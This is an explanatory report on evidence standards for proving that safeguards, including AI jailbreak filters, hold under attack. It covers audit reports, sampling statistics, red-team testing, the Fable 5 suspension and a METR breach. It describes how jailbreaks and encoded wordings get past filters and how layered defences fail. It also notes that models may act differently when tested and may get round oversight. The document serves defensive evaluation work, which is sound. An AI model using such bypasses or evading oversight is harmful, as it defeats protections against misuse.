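# Evidence standards for showing that safeguards hold under attack

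## What it means to show that a safeguard holds

A safeguard, which auditors call a control, is a measure meant to prevent, detect or limit a harm. Examples include a rule that two people must sign a large payment and software that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent. Organisations have long had to show outsiders that their safeguards exist and run, and auditors check that they do. A safeguard is effective under attack if it still works when a capable person or system is trying to defeat it. Showing this is a different job from showing that the safeguard exists and runs.

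The difference matters more as the model behind the safeguard becomes more dangerous. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model can, with the right tools, find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Whether such a model is safe to offer to the public depends heavily on whether its safeguards hold.

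### Three claims about one filter

The owner of a filter that blocks requests for weapons instructions before they reach a chatbot could make three different claims about it. The first is that the filter is well designed, meaning that it will block such requests if it works as intended. The second is that it ran all year, meaning that every request went through it and nobody switched it off. The third is that it stops a determined attacker, someone who wants the instructions and will spend time and skill on getting them.

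Financial auditors have exact terms for the first two claims. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the rules for audits of companies listed in the United States, defines them in *AS 2201*. A control has design effectiveness if, when competent people with the right authority operate it as prescribed, it meets the company's objectives and can prevent or detect errors or fraud that would materially distort the accounts. It has operating effectiveness if it operates as designed and the person performing it has the necessary authority and competence.

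On paper, the first claim already contains the third, because that definition of design mentions fraud and a fraudster is an attacker. But the evidence ordinarily accepted for the first claim does not establish the third. An auditor tests design by questioning staff, watching them work and reading documents, and a walkthrough, in which the auditor follows one transaction through the company's process, is ordinarily enough. The auditor considers what could go wrong but need not try to make it go wrong. The equivalent for the filter would be to read its specification, send it a few plainly forbidden requests and look through its logs. A filter could pass all of that and still let through any request written in a code that the chatbot can read and the filter cannot. SC Media, a cybersecurity outlet, describes the same failure in AI systems generally, where policy rules exist in the documentation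 but enforcement fails under the conditions the rules were written for.

The third claim also doesn't imply the second. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI's production safeguards were off, as part of its testing procedure, when its testing led to the exploitation of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes those safeguards would have prevented the incident. If that is right, the safeguards could have stopped the attack but didn't because they were off, so the useful question for an auditor to ask would have been whether they were running.

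### Average failures and chosen failures

A well-designed filter can run all year and still be defeated by one person, because attacks are driven by incentives and ordinary failures are not. *Schneider on Security* traces component failures to natural events whose rates nobody controls, and operator errors to training, competence and interface design. Such failures, like worn-out disks and typing mistakes, arrive at some average rate, so last year's count is a fair guide to next year's if conditions stay much the same. Past attack counts are a much poorer guide, since a new reward or a new trick can quickly change the number of attacks.

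Anderson and Needham, in *Programming Satan's Computer*, call a system that goes wrong by accident Murphy's computer and one controlled by an opponent Satan's computer. Satan's computer gives answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". Schneier, in *Security Engineering*, adds that the opponent tries to cause the worst failure "again and again". Because of this repetition, a failure rate averaged over accidents doesn't predict how often a system will fail under attack.

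Suppose the filter receives 100,000 requests for weapons instructions in a year, nearly all from people who ask plainly, and misses 10 of them, a miss rate of 1 in 10,000. Then one attacker finds a wording that the filter does not recognise and uses it for 200 more questions, enough to cover a whole process from ingredients to delivery. The filter misses 195 of these, so its miss rate for this attacker is 97.5%. Over the year it has still blocked 99.8% of harmful requests, and a manager who reads only that figure will not notice the failure.

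Finding a wording that gets through takes work, but less than the rate of 1 in 10,000 suggests. If each wording had that chance of success, someone trying them blindly would have a 63% chance of at least one success in 10,000 tries, and a program can make the tries. Most attackers do better than this because they learn from each refusal. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, looked at developers' own figures for prompt injection (inputs crafted to get round a model's safeguards) against major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. With ten tries, attackers succeeded about half the time. If the tries were independent, a model with that result would resist about 93% of single attempts. Whether 93% or 50% is the right figure to use depends on how many tries the attacker gets.

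A fraud against a British bank is the classic case of a failure that someone found once and then reused. According to Anderson and Needham, the bank wanted its cash machines to work while its mainframes were busy overnight, so it encrypted each customer's PIN and wrote it on the card's magnetic strip. The machines held the key and could check the PIN without the mainframes. But nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A criminal with a card-encoding machine discovered that he could put someone else's account number on his own card and withdraw the victim's money with his own PIN. He taught the trick to others, and the fraud led to at least two criminal trials and forced the bank to move to fully online processing. Random damage to a magnetic strip would almost never turn one valid account number into another, so the rate of accidental failure was close to zero. The PIN check also ran correctly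 on every fraudulent withdrawal, so an auditor testing whether it operated effectively would have concluded that it did.

Under the auditing standard AS 2201, an auditor can call a control effective even if it sometimes lapses, because internal control never gives absolute assurance. This tolerance is reasonable when lapses are random, since a few of them do limited damage. It becomes dangerous when someone can choose which lapse to cause and how often.

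A long record without a known failure is also weaker evidence than it looks. Anderson and Needham report that a disastrous flaw went unnoticed for twelve years in one published security protocol and for seventeen in another, which Needham had helped write. Both protocols were only a few messages long, and any expert could read them.

Measurements of AI filters show the same pattern. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared ten guardrail models, which are AI models that filter for other models. One of them, Qwen3Guard-8B, correctly classified 85.3% of the full test set but only 33.8% of new prompts that came from no public dataset. Unfamiliar material was enough to cause that drop, and an adaptive attack, which someone designs or revises with knowledge of the particular defence, is a harder test. *How Diverse Are Layered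 Safeguards?* (2026) recounts how defences that looked robust against a fixed list of attacks have repeatedly failed once the attacker optimised against the system actually in use.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model so that it does what its safeguards should block. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, whose team attacks the safeguards of leading AI models, compares the more serious kind to a recipe: once someone has it, they can consistently get harmful and accurate answers. The example's figure of 195 misses in 200 is invented but plausible. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, posed as an attacker against leading companies' systems. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best jailbreaks it found extracted forbidden answers with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

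### The layers around an AI model

Any one safeguard can fail, so developers put several around a model, a practice called defence in depth. The innermost safeguard is training the model itself to refuse dangerous requests. The next layer is classifiers, smaller AI systems that read the model's inputs and outputs and block what looks harmful. One design from the developer Anthropic works in two stages. A probe that uses little compute examines the model's internal activity in every exchange and flags anything suspicious for a stronger classifier, which reads both sides of the conversation.

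Access checks determine who may use which version of the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes one model that the company released in September 2026 in two forms with different levels of safeguards. The form for general use, Claude Fable 5.1, has extra barriers in biology and cybersecurity. The developer can also monitor use after the fact by searching past activity for patterns of abuse. This monitoring mostly detects and escalates possible abuse. As *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains, it reduces risk only if an alert leads to timely action, such as a human review or a cut in access.

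The remaining layer protects the model's files, above all its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. OpenAI listed encryption, isolated testing environments and restricted network access among its measures for a model as capable as Astra. The other layers depend on this one. AISI has found that basic techniques easily remove the trained-in refusals from open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and whoever runs the files can disable the separate monitors.

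Layered safeguards multiply protection only if they fail independently. Two filters that each miss 1 request in 100 will together miss 1 in 10,000, but only if a request that gets past the first is no more likely than any other to get past the second. An attacker looks for wording that gets past both. If such wording exists, the second filter adds little protection against that attacker, however well it performs on ordinary traffic. Bengio and colleagues note that attacks built to break each layer in turn can defeat even several layers.

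### What a checkable claim needs

No developer can promise that a safeguard will withstand every attacker. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes making any AI model fully proof against jailbreaks as "probably impossible". To be usable, a claim that a safeguard holds must therefore specify the attacker. A threat model states who the attacker is, what they want, and what skill, access, time and money they have. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* has developers state these things at the outset, along with what the safeguard must prevent. The research organisation FAR.AI expressed the attacker's limit in money when it tested four leading models in July 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that two of them withstood every attack FAR.AI ran, with no broadly reusable jailbreak found below an estimated $14,000. Others can check that claim, but it does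 not cover what an attacker with more money could do.

A red team is the group of people or programs engaged to attack a system to find its weaknesses. Its results contribute to assurance, which is justified confidence in a claim, given to someone who cannot check the claim directly. The US standards agency NIST lists several definitions of assurance. One of them has separate requirements for functions that perform correctly, protection against unintentional errors, and "sufficient resistance to intentional penetration or by-pass", so evidence that a system meets the first two does not show that it meets the third.

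How much a successful attack matters depends on uplift, which is how much the AI system adds to what the attacker could already do with other tools. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the uplift would have been large. The same safeguard failure today would provide no uplift, because every scanner detects the flaw.

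An evidence standard is a rule, set in advance, for what evidence is enough to accept a claim. The events of June 2026 showed what happens without one. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government put export controls on it, having learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic suspended the model for all users. It then reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, which would mean the bypass gave attackers almost no added capability, and it trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The model came back on 1 July. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the finding being minor, but its complaint that developers and governments had no agreed standard for when to act was fair. The 99% figure would not have been enough under any sensible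 standard, because it covers one known technique and doesn't measure how well the safeguards block new ones.

### Where the pressure comes from

Pressure on a safeguard comes from inside a company as well as from outside attackers, such as criminals, hostile states and people who enjoy breaking things. An employee may steal, but an insider can also weaken a safeguard without any criminal intent. Anthropic's new classifier, for example, flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. False alarms like these annoy customers, so the people who sell a model have a standing reason to want a looser filter, and they often work for the same company that produces the evidence that the filter is tight enough.

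AI systems can themselves put pressure on safeguards from inside, as the Hugging Face incident showed. Leading developers' security commitments cover internal as well as external adversaries, and California requires companies to assess catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including the risk of models getting round oversight, according to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026). Testing such systems is difficult because AI models can sometimes tell a test from real use and may behave differently in each.

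Anyone who has to produce or judge evidence under these conditions first reads what the compliance evidence establishes, then states the claim, has the safeguard attacked and works out how much the result shows. They then choose who verifies it, deal with parties that have a reason to look safe, and build an argument that stays current. It makes sense to compare the result with what laws, standards and company policies accept only after these steps.

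## Reading a compliance report

When customers ask a software company how it protects their data, it often answers with a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report. For this report, a licensed accountant follows rules from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) to examine the controls that a supplier uses to protect its customers' information, and gives an opinion on them. The examination can cover any of five subjects: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The AICPA is revising the SOC 2 criteria and will take comments until 15 January 2027, according to *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026).

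Companies tend to present the result as a pass. In *Announcing our SOC 2 Type II Compliance*, for instance, the AI company Goodfire tells its partners that it is "SOC 2 Type II compliant". Accountants never use the word "compliance" in these examinations, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*. In the same journal's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, Amy Pawlicki, a vice president of the AICPA, says that SOC 2 offers as much assurance as an audit of financial statements but is not a certification. The distinction matters because each company writes its own controls and chooses which of the five subjects to include, so two clean reports can rest on very different tests.

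### From the company's description to the auditor's opinion

Mango Practice's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2026) is an ordinary compliance report. Mango sells practice-management software to nearly 2,000 firms, most of them accounting firms. Its management described the system, chose the criteria, identified the risks and listed the controls. The chief financial officer then signed an assertion that those controls were suitably designed and had operated effectively from 1 December 2024 to 30 November 2025.

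The auditor, A-LIGN Assurance, tested the listed controls in four ways. It asked staff about them (inquiry), watched staff apply them (observation), read documents and system settings (inspection), and repeated some procedures itself (re-performance). One of Mango's controls requires new employees to complete a background check before they start. To test it, the auditor read the policy and looked at the completed forms for a sample of new hires. It reported "No exceptions noted", meaning it found no case in which the control did not work as described.

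At the end, the auditor gives an opinion with "reasonable assurance", which means high confidence but not certainty. The opinion is that the controls worked well enough to provide reasonable assurance, again not certainty, that Mango kept its security commitments.

The tables of tests are worth reading closely. One criterion in the Mango report is that the board of directors is independent of management and oversees its controls. The eight controls listed under it all concern managers, and none mentions a board. A small company may have good reasons for this, but a reader who looks only at the column of clean results will miss it. The auditor checked that executives were independent of the people who run key controls by inspecting an organisational chart and a matrix of controls. These show who reports to whom, but not how anyone behaves. The test of annual performance reviews appears under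 three criteria, so the number of clean rows overstates the number of separate tests.

An auditor can report exceptions and still give a favorable opinion, and a report with a few exceptions may be more informative than one with none. Management often explains what went wrong. In HostedScan's report, that explanation is in a separate section, outside the description that the auditor examined, so a reader has only the company's word that it fixed the problem.

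### Type 1 reports, financial audits and ISO certificates

A Type 1 report covers only the design of the controls on a single date, not whether anyone operated them. A Type 2 report like Mango's also covers their operation over a period, but the company can choose a short one. The reports of the materials-software company QuesTek Innovations (2025) and the payments-software firm Fragment Foundries (*System and Organization Controls Report*, 2025) each cover three months. A quarterly control might run only once in that time.

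Audits of financial controls go further in some respects. Under AS 2201, the auditor rather than the company chooses which controls to test, starting from the ways the accounts could be seriously wrong. The PCAOB ranks the four kinds of test by how strong their evidence ordinarily is, from inquiry up to re-performance, and doesn't accept inquiry alone. It tells auditors that controls are usually more likely to miss fraud than honest error, and has them look for controls that stop managers from overriding the others. It also tells them to vary their tests from year to year so that the company can't predict them.

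Even the strongest test on that list follows the control's own procedure. Suppose a clerk approves an invoice if it matches a purchase order, and a fraudster has forged both. An auditor who repeats the comparison will find the same match and record that the control worked. Good results in earlier years can also justify less testing in later ones. That is reasonable for a process that fails at a steady rate, but it also helps an attacker, who may target a control that has never given trouble.

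Organisations can be certified against ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. An organisation has to assess its own risks, decide what to do about them, and explain in a Statement of Applicability which of the standard's 93 reference controls it has adopted or left out. An accredited certifier reviews the documents and then visits to check whether the organisation follows them. The certificate lasts three years, with lighter surveillance audits in between. ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same model to managing AI systems.

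The certifier attests that the organisation has a working process for finding and treating security risks. This is useful to know, but an organisation with a good process can still choose a weak control. The certificate is also much less informative than a SOC 2 report, since it normally gives a short statement of scope and no test results. A customer who receives a certificate should also ask for the Statement of Applicability.

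### What a clean sample proves

Auditors rarely check every record, so most findings about operation rest on samples. Suppose an auditor draws n records at random and finds no failure. If the control fails in a share p of cases, the chance of drawing n good records in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one for which that chance is 5%:

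(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an auditor tests 25 records and finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on the control's failure rate is 11.3%. With 60 clean records, it is 4.9%. Dividing 3 by the number of records gives nearly the same answers. A control that fails one time in nine would still produce a clean sample of 25 in about one audit out of 20. The auditor would need 299 clean records to bring the bound below 1%, and 2,995 to bring it below 0.1%. Samples of around 25 are common. In its tests of background checks, Mango's auditor refers to "a sample of new hires" but does not give its size, so a reader cannot calculate the bound.

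The formula assumes that the sample is small compared with the whole. If a company hired 40 people in the year and the auditor checked 25 of them, a clean result would mean, with 95% confidence, that at most two of the 40 had no background check. The formula also assumes that the records were drawn at random. An auditor may have good reasons to pick records by judgement instead, but then no such figure can be calculated from the result.

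This bound applies only to the records on the list from which the auditor drew the sample, for the period of the report. The list usually comes from the company, and often from software that collects evidence automatically. MNCPA's *2024 Spring PR Prompts* (2024), guidance from Minnesota's society of accountants, warns that auditors may rely on such tools without adequately testing whether they work as intended. If the company gave a contractor an account without telling the personnel department, that account is probably missing from the list, in which case even a larger sample would not include it.

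Suppose a company has a control that closes the accounts of people who leave. In a year with 500 leavers, an auditor checks 25 of their accounts and finds them all closed. That result would still be plausible if as many as 55 of the 500 accounts were open. This may be tolerable for a company worried about untidy administration, but an intruder needs only one open account. If exactly one of the 500 is open, the auditor's sample has a 5% chance of including it.

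More sampling would help here, because an open account is an ordinary failure that anyone who checks the account can see. It would not help with a control that works on every record in the list but fails on an input nobody has tried. The British cash machines that accepted a criminal's own PIN for other people's accounts would have passed a test of 60 or 60,000 withdrawals if all of them were by honest customers. Automated controls get especially light testing because the PCAOB generally expects them to be lower risk if the company manages its computer systems well. A program does treat the same input the same way each time, but an attacker supplies a different input.

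### What the audit leaves outside

A SOC 2 examination can exclude parts that are central to the service. Mango's software runs on Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, and the auditor did not examine either. The report assumes that both companies control who enters their data centres, among other things. It also lists ten duties for Mango's customers, such as keeping passwords safe and closing the accounts of staff who leave. Dividing the work like this is normal and the auditor states it openly, but it means that the audit did not cover attacks in which someone logs in with a customer's stolen password. The customer reading the report is responsible for preventing those attacks, and may not realise it.

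A compliance report also leaves out controls that the company did not list. Mango Practice's auditor examined only the criteria and controls that management had specified. The auditor does consider whether those controls are suitable for the criteria, so it should notice a glaring gap, but it may miss one that only a specialist attacker would recognise.

A breach at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of AI models and holds confidential material from their developers, shows how much the boundary can matter. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025), which the auditor signed in December 2025, is a Type 1 report on its evaluation platform as of 1 August 2025. It excludes developers' sandboxes and non-production accounts. In March 2026, according to METR (2026), an attacker found a website that one of its researchers was running on a personal cloud machine. The researcher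 had built the site with an AI coding tool, and a flaw in the site silently switched off the login check. The attacker asked an AI agent on the machine for its access key and got it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of computing credits, which METR was slow to notice because its own work regularly produces heavy use and spurious errors.

Two months later, attackers systematically probed METR's public systems. METR had accidentally left a database open to queries through its public viewer of test transcripts, and the database contained some sensitive data by mistake. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. METR believes that no attacker reached sensitive information in either case. Nothing in its account contradicts the auditor's opinion, because a personal machine was never part of the audited platform and a Type 1 report does not cover events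 after its date. But whoever stole the key in March was probably searching newly registered websites for poorly secured ones, and had no reason to stay within the scope of an audit.

Auditors explicitly disclaim any judgment about whether a control would stop an attack. The Mango and METR reports both list "the circumvention of controls" among the inherent limitations of any system of control. Some companies have testers attack their systems and list these tests as a control; METR's commitments include penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break in. An auditor can then confirm that a test is scheduled or, in a Type 2 report, that it took place. A separate document, which the customer has to request, describes what the testers tried and how far they got.

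### Breaches at certified companies

Target's 2013 breach is the best-known case of a company being breached despite a security certificate. In September of that year, assessors certified the American retailer as meeting PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, as its chief executive, Gregg Steinhafel, later confirmed. Attackers got into its network with credentials stolen from a refrigeration contractor and, from late November, copied the details of about 40 million payment cards from its tills. Target had recently installed software to detect such intrusions, and it raised alerts, but staff did not act on them in time. An auditor who checked only that the software was installed and producing alerts would have missed this failure.

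Visa's Ellen Richey gave the card industry's reply to such cases in 2009, after a breach at Heartland Payment Systems, which also had a certificate. She said that investigators had never found a breached company to be compliant at the time of its breach. That may well be true, since companies do let controls lapse after the assessor leaves. But investigators who already know where the intruder got in will look much harder at that spot than an assessor who has to cover the whole company. If every breached company is found to have been noncompliant, no breach counts against the standard, but the certificate loses much of its use. Customers have to rely on it before a breach, when they cannot tell which certified companies would pass such an inspection.

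Two or three famous cases show that a company can suffer a serious, avoidable breach within a few weeks of receiving a genuine certificate. They are too few to establish how often certified companies suffer breaches, or whether those companies fare worse than others.

### Reports without real testing

All of this assumes that the auditor did the work. In March 2026, the anonymous writer DeepDelver (2026) alleged in *Delve* that Delve, a compliance software startup, had produced fake evidence and written auditors' conclusions for firms that then signed them. The allegations rest largely on a spreadsheet, open to anyone with the link, that pointed to hundreds of draft reports. Captain Compliance, another compliance vendor, reports in *The Delve Scandal* that 494 SOC 2 reports were analysed and describes conclusions already filled in.

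The accusation against Delve remains unproven. Delve disputes parts of the claims, according to the law blog Workplace Privacy Report, and responded by promising clearer labels on its templates. AICPA confirms in a notice on its *System and Organization Controls* page that it is looking into anonymous allegations against a compliance vendor, which it does not name.

The problem extends beyond that case, whatever its outcome. Dozens of vendors now sell tools that gather evidence for SOC 2 examinations, and some promise results within weeks or even hours. Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, told the Journal of Accountancy that any five reports from some providers would be identical apart from the client's logo. O'Brien's firm competes with those providers, but the AICPA's quality reviewers now share the concern. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to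 address SOC 2 risks* describes guidance issued in May 2026 for the accountants who review other firms' work. Under the guidance, a reviewer should find that a firm's engagements do not meet professional standards if their risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical because nobody fitted them to the client. Reviewers who see warning signs will often compare about five engagements, since a single file can look good on its own.

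Firms in the peer review programme are reviewed only every three years, according to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025), and a firm outside it may never be reviewed. Pawlicki maintains that most companies hire credible auditors and that most auditors use the tools properly, which is probably right. But a customer may be unable to tell a made-up report from an honest one, because both can contain the same sentences, including "No exceptions noted".

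### The case for basic controls

Compliance work is useful because most attackers try stolen passwords and old software flaws against thousands of organisations and move on from those that resist. Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme launched in 2014, addresses these attacks with five controls: firewalls, secure settings, access control, protection against malware, and prompt updates. Organisations at the basic level fill in a questionnaire, which an assessor checks. At the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor tests the systems directly.

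The British government cites insurance data in which organisations with these controls make 92% fewer claims than those without. A gap that large deserves attention, but it may reflect which organisations choose to certify rather than what the scheme achieves. Suppose that 0.4% of careful organisations and 5% of careless ones make a claim each year, and that all the careful ones certify and none of the careless ones do. Certified organisations will then make 92% fewer claims even if certification changes nothing. Claims may also undercount incidents at certified organisations, because small British organisations can get cyber cover with their certificate and may forget they have it.

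However, selection effects weaken the evidence for the certificate more than the evidence for the controls. Careful organisations may be safer precisely because they install updates and restrict access, with or without a scheme. A Lancaster University study published in 2015 avoided comparing different kinds of firm. It took the networks of small businesses and worked out what 200 known vulnerabilities would let an attacker do with and without the five controls. The controls fully or partly dealt with the great majority of the vulnerabilities. The attacks were remote and used widely available tools, so the result is good evidence about common crime but weak evidence about an opponent who designs an attack for one target.

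The same holds for the layers around an AI model. A developer that controls access to the model's files and can prove that its filters were on has removed the easiest routes of attack, and an audit can check both cheaply. It makes sense to confirm that all traffic goes through a filter before paying experts to attack it.

### Questions to put to a report

A reader with an hour to spend on a compliance report could use these questions, which apply to most kinds.

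- Which system did the auditor examine, and is it the one the customer will use? Test accounts, staff members' own machines and cloud hosts are common omissions.
- Did the auditor test operation or only design, and between which dates? Companies often cover the months since with a letter from management, which no auditor has checked.
- Do the listed controls answer the criterion next to them, or merely something related to it?
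- How did the auditor test the few controls on which the service really depends? The Journal of Accountancy warns that rushed examinations may lean on inquiry, in which the auditor takes the client's word.
- How many records did the auditor check, from whose list, and who picked them? A clean random sample of n leaves room for a failure rate of about 3/n.
- Which controls had exceptions? One late account closure may deserve more attention than a dozen unsigned handbooks.
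- What is left for the customer to do, and is anyone doing it?
- Is the auditor licensed, and what did its last peer review find? If another supplier uses the same firm, comparing the two reports takes a few minutes.
- Has anyone tried to defeat the controls? If so, the customer needs to see who tried, when, with what access, and what they managed to do.

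## Stating the claim before testing it

A developer's claim that its safeguards are robust is too vague for a test to refute. If a red team gets through, the developer can say that the attack was unrealistic or the output harmless, and if nobody gets through, a critic can say that the testers were too weak. Both can argue this in good faith because nobody agreed beforehand on how to interpret the results. The remedy is to write down, before anyone attacks, which result would show that the safeguards had failed.

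For the filter that blocks requests for weapons instructions, the claim might be:

> An attacker with an ordinary paid account, 40 hours and $2,000 will not find a technique that gets correct answers to more than 5 of 50 questions about making a nerve agent. The attacker is skilled at attacking chatbots but has no training in chemistry. The developer has not seen the questions. The claim expires on 1 March, or earlier if the model or the filter changes.

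These numbers are invented, and another developer could defend different ones. But a tester who gets six correct answers on the second day has refuted the claim, regardless of how anyone defines "robust".

### The choices inside a claim

A claim about safeguards should first name the harm they are meant to prevent. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, covers three areas: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks, and AI systems that act on their own, for instance by improving themselves. Nobody can test a whole area like these, so the claim also needs a task that a tester can attempt, such as a list of questions covering the production of one weapon. The result can depend heavily on which harm is chosen. In December 2025, Davies reported that getting models to assist with biological misuse took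 about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. A developer that quoted only the five-hour figure would be telling the truth but would mislead a customer worried about some other harm.

The attacker's skill has two parts: knowledge of the subject and knowledge of how to manipulate AI models. A chemist may know exactly what to ask but not how to get past a refusal, while a practised jailbreaker may get answers without noticing that they are wrong. Safeguards that stop each of them separately may fail when the two work together, so a claim about "novices" should specify whether they lack subject knowledge, jailbreaking skill, or both.

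Access covers which version of the model the attacker can use, how many accounts they can open, and what happens once the developer catches them. Testers rarely have the same access as attackers. A developer may exempt its testers from the bans that would stop a criminal after an hour, which makes the test harder for the safeguards to pass. It may also give testers only two weeks when a criminal has a year, which makes the test easier to pass. A report on the test should state both differences.

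Without a budget, the claim is almost certainly false, because Davies found that every leading model remained open to jailbreaks. Some models nevertheless went from lasting ten minutes to lasting seven hours within six months. That is a 42-fold improvement, and a test that recorded only whether the safeguards broke would have missed it. Money belongs in the budget too, since it buys computing time and skilled help. (Evaluators of smart cards fold time, expertise, access and equipment into one score, called attack potential.)

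Besides a definition of success, the test needs a grader who knows the subject, because a jailbroken model may answer every question and get the chemistry wrong. The example allows five correct answers to account for facts that anyone could find in a textbook. The number of questions also matters, because a single forbidden answer is a much smaller failure than a technique that helps a user through a whole harmful process.

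Residual risk, the risk that remains with the safeguards in place, is the choice that developers find easiest to leave out. Suppose 200 people a year make a serious attempt of the kind described in the claim, and each has an independent 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^200, or 87%. One success may be enough, because whoever finds a technique can publish it. If the developer wants to keep the yearly chance of a break at 5%, the chance p of success per attempt has to satisfy

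(1 − p)^200 = 0.95, so p = 1 − 0.95^(1/200) ≈ 0.026%

That rate is about 1 in 3,900, and no human red team is large enough to demonstrate a rate that low directly. The developer can either accept a higher chance of a break and show that monitoring and bans would limit the damage, or restrict access so that fewer people can try. Both choices are defensible, but outsiders can judge the choice only if the developer states it.

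Finally, the claim needs an end date. Developers retrain models and adjust filters, and even if they change nothing, attackers publish new methods. A result from March may therefore mean little by September.

A claim can meet all these conditions and still be a bad one. A developer that has already attacked its filter in private knows roughly what the filter will withstand, and can write a claim just inside that limit. To avoid this, the developer should base the claim on the harm the filter is meant to prevent and the likely attackers, and finalize it before the results come in.

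### The AI Security Institute's five steps

AISI's principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse start with the harm to be prevented. The principles have five steps, and AISI supplies a template of questions for developers to answer.

1. State the requirements. The developer starts from its usage policy or safety framework and rewrites each rule for users as a requirement on the safeguards. A policy might forbid users to carry out cyberattacks with the model. The matching requirement is that the safeguards prevent users from doing so. The developer adds which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them.
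2. Set out the safeguards plan. This lists the measures that keep attackers away from the system, the measures that stop people who have access from getting harmful output, and the maintenance that keeps both working. Protection against theft of the model is outside the plan. The developer can withhold commercially sensitive details from some readers.
3. Gather evidence that the safeguards are sufficient. Red teams can attack the whole system or one component at a time. The developer can also run fixed sets of harmful requests, or have AI systems search for weaknesses. Outside parties should collect some of this evidence or assess what the developer has collected.
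4. Plan regular reassessment. New jailbreaks appear after launch, and so do better ways of testing.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan for reassessment are enough. The developer writes a justification, gives it to relevant outsiders to criticise, and may publish a redacted version.

For the weapons filter, the first step would produce a claim like the one above. The second would list the filter along with the model's own refusals, the checks on new accounts and the staff who review alerts. This list helps because the red team in the third step can then report which safeguards it defeated and which it did not encounter.

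The plan has two gaps that a developer should close for itself. First, a requirement that safeguards "prevent" cyberattacks sets no limit on the attacker, so a single success by anyone would refute it, and on Davies' evidence every developer would fail. The first step therefore has to state the attacker's budget. Second, the developer decides what counts as sufficient only at the end, when it has its results and probably a launch date. Nothing in the five steps stops it from deciding then that six answers out of 50 are tolerable. Setting the pass mark in the first step takes no extra work and removes that temptation.

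### The Fable 5 dispute

Setting such a threshold is hard in cybersecurity. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that every member company has published a framework naming advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but says that setting and evaluating thresholds for these threats can be difficult. Four months later, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about whether one bypass meant a model's safeguards had failed.

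Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that the company gave only to trusted partners for defensive security work. The US government, AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unblocks a wide range of harmful requests. Anthropic warned at launch that narrower bypasses existed and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually.

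On 12 June the government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own non-citizen staff, from using either model. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the government's letter cited national security authorities but gave no specific details of the concern, and officials had supplied only verbal evidence of a bypass. The company objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that applying the same standard to all leading developers would essentially halt their new releases.

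That argument is right if the standard was "no bypass of any kind", but we can't tell whether it was, because the government did not publish its reasons. Antipov (2026), in *Белый дом требует чуда* ("The White House demands a miracle"), reported on 18 June that the White House had ordered Anthropic to make Fable 5 completely invulnerable, and that technical specialists dismissed the demand as fantasy. One report on a Russian security news site is weak evidence of what American officials wanted. If they did demand complete invulnerability, they later settled for less, since Anthropic never promised a model that nobody could jailbreak.

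The way the dispute ended is better evidence of the government's position. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it could restore Mythos 5 to selected organisations. His letter mentioned "significant progress" and the company's commitment to work with the government on protocols and standards for security assessments, which suggests that officials wanted a procedure for assessing security as well as a fix. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Tom's Hardware. By Anthropic's own account, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

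Officials had a reasonable case for acting quickly. A bypass surfaced within three days of launch, despite thousands of hours of earlier testing. Anthropic had described the underlying model as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Officials could not know within days how far the bypass reached, and ending a suspension would be easier than taking a technique back from criminals. But the order sorted users by nationality, which has little to do with who can use a jailbreak. It also left unclear what the company would have to show to get the models back.

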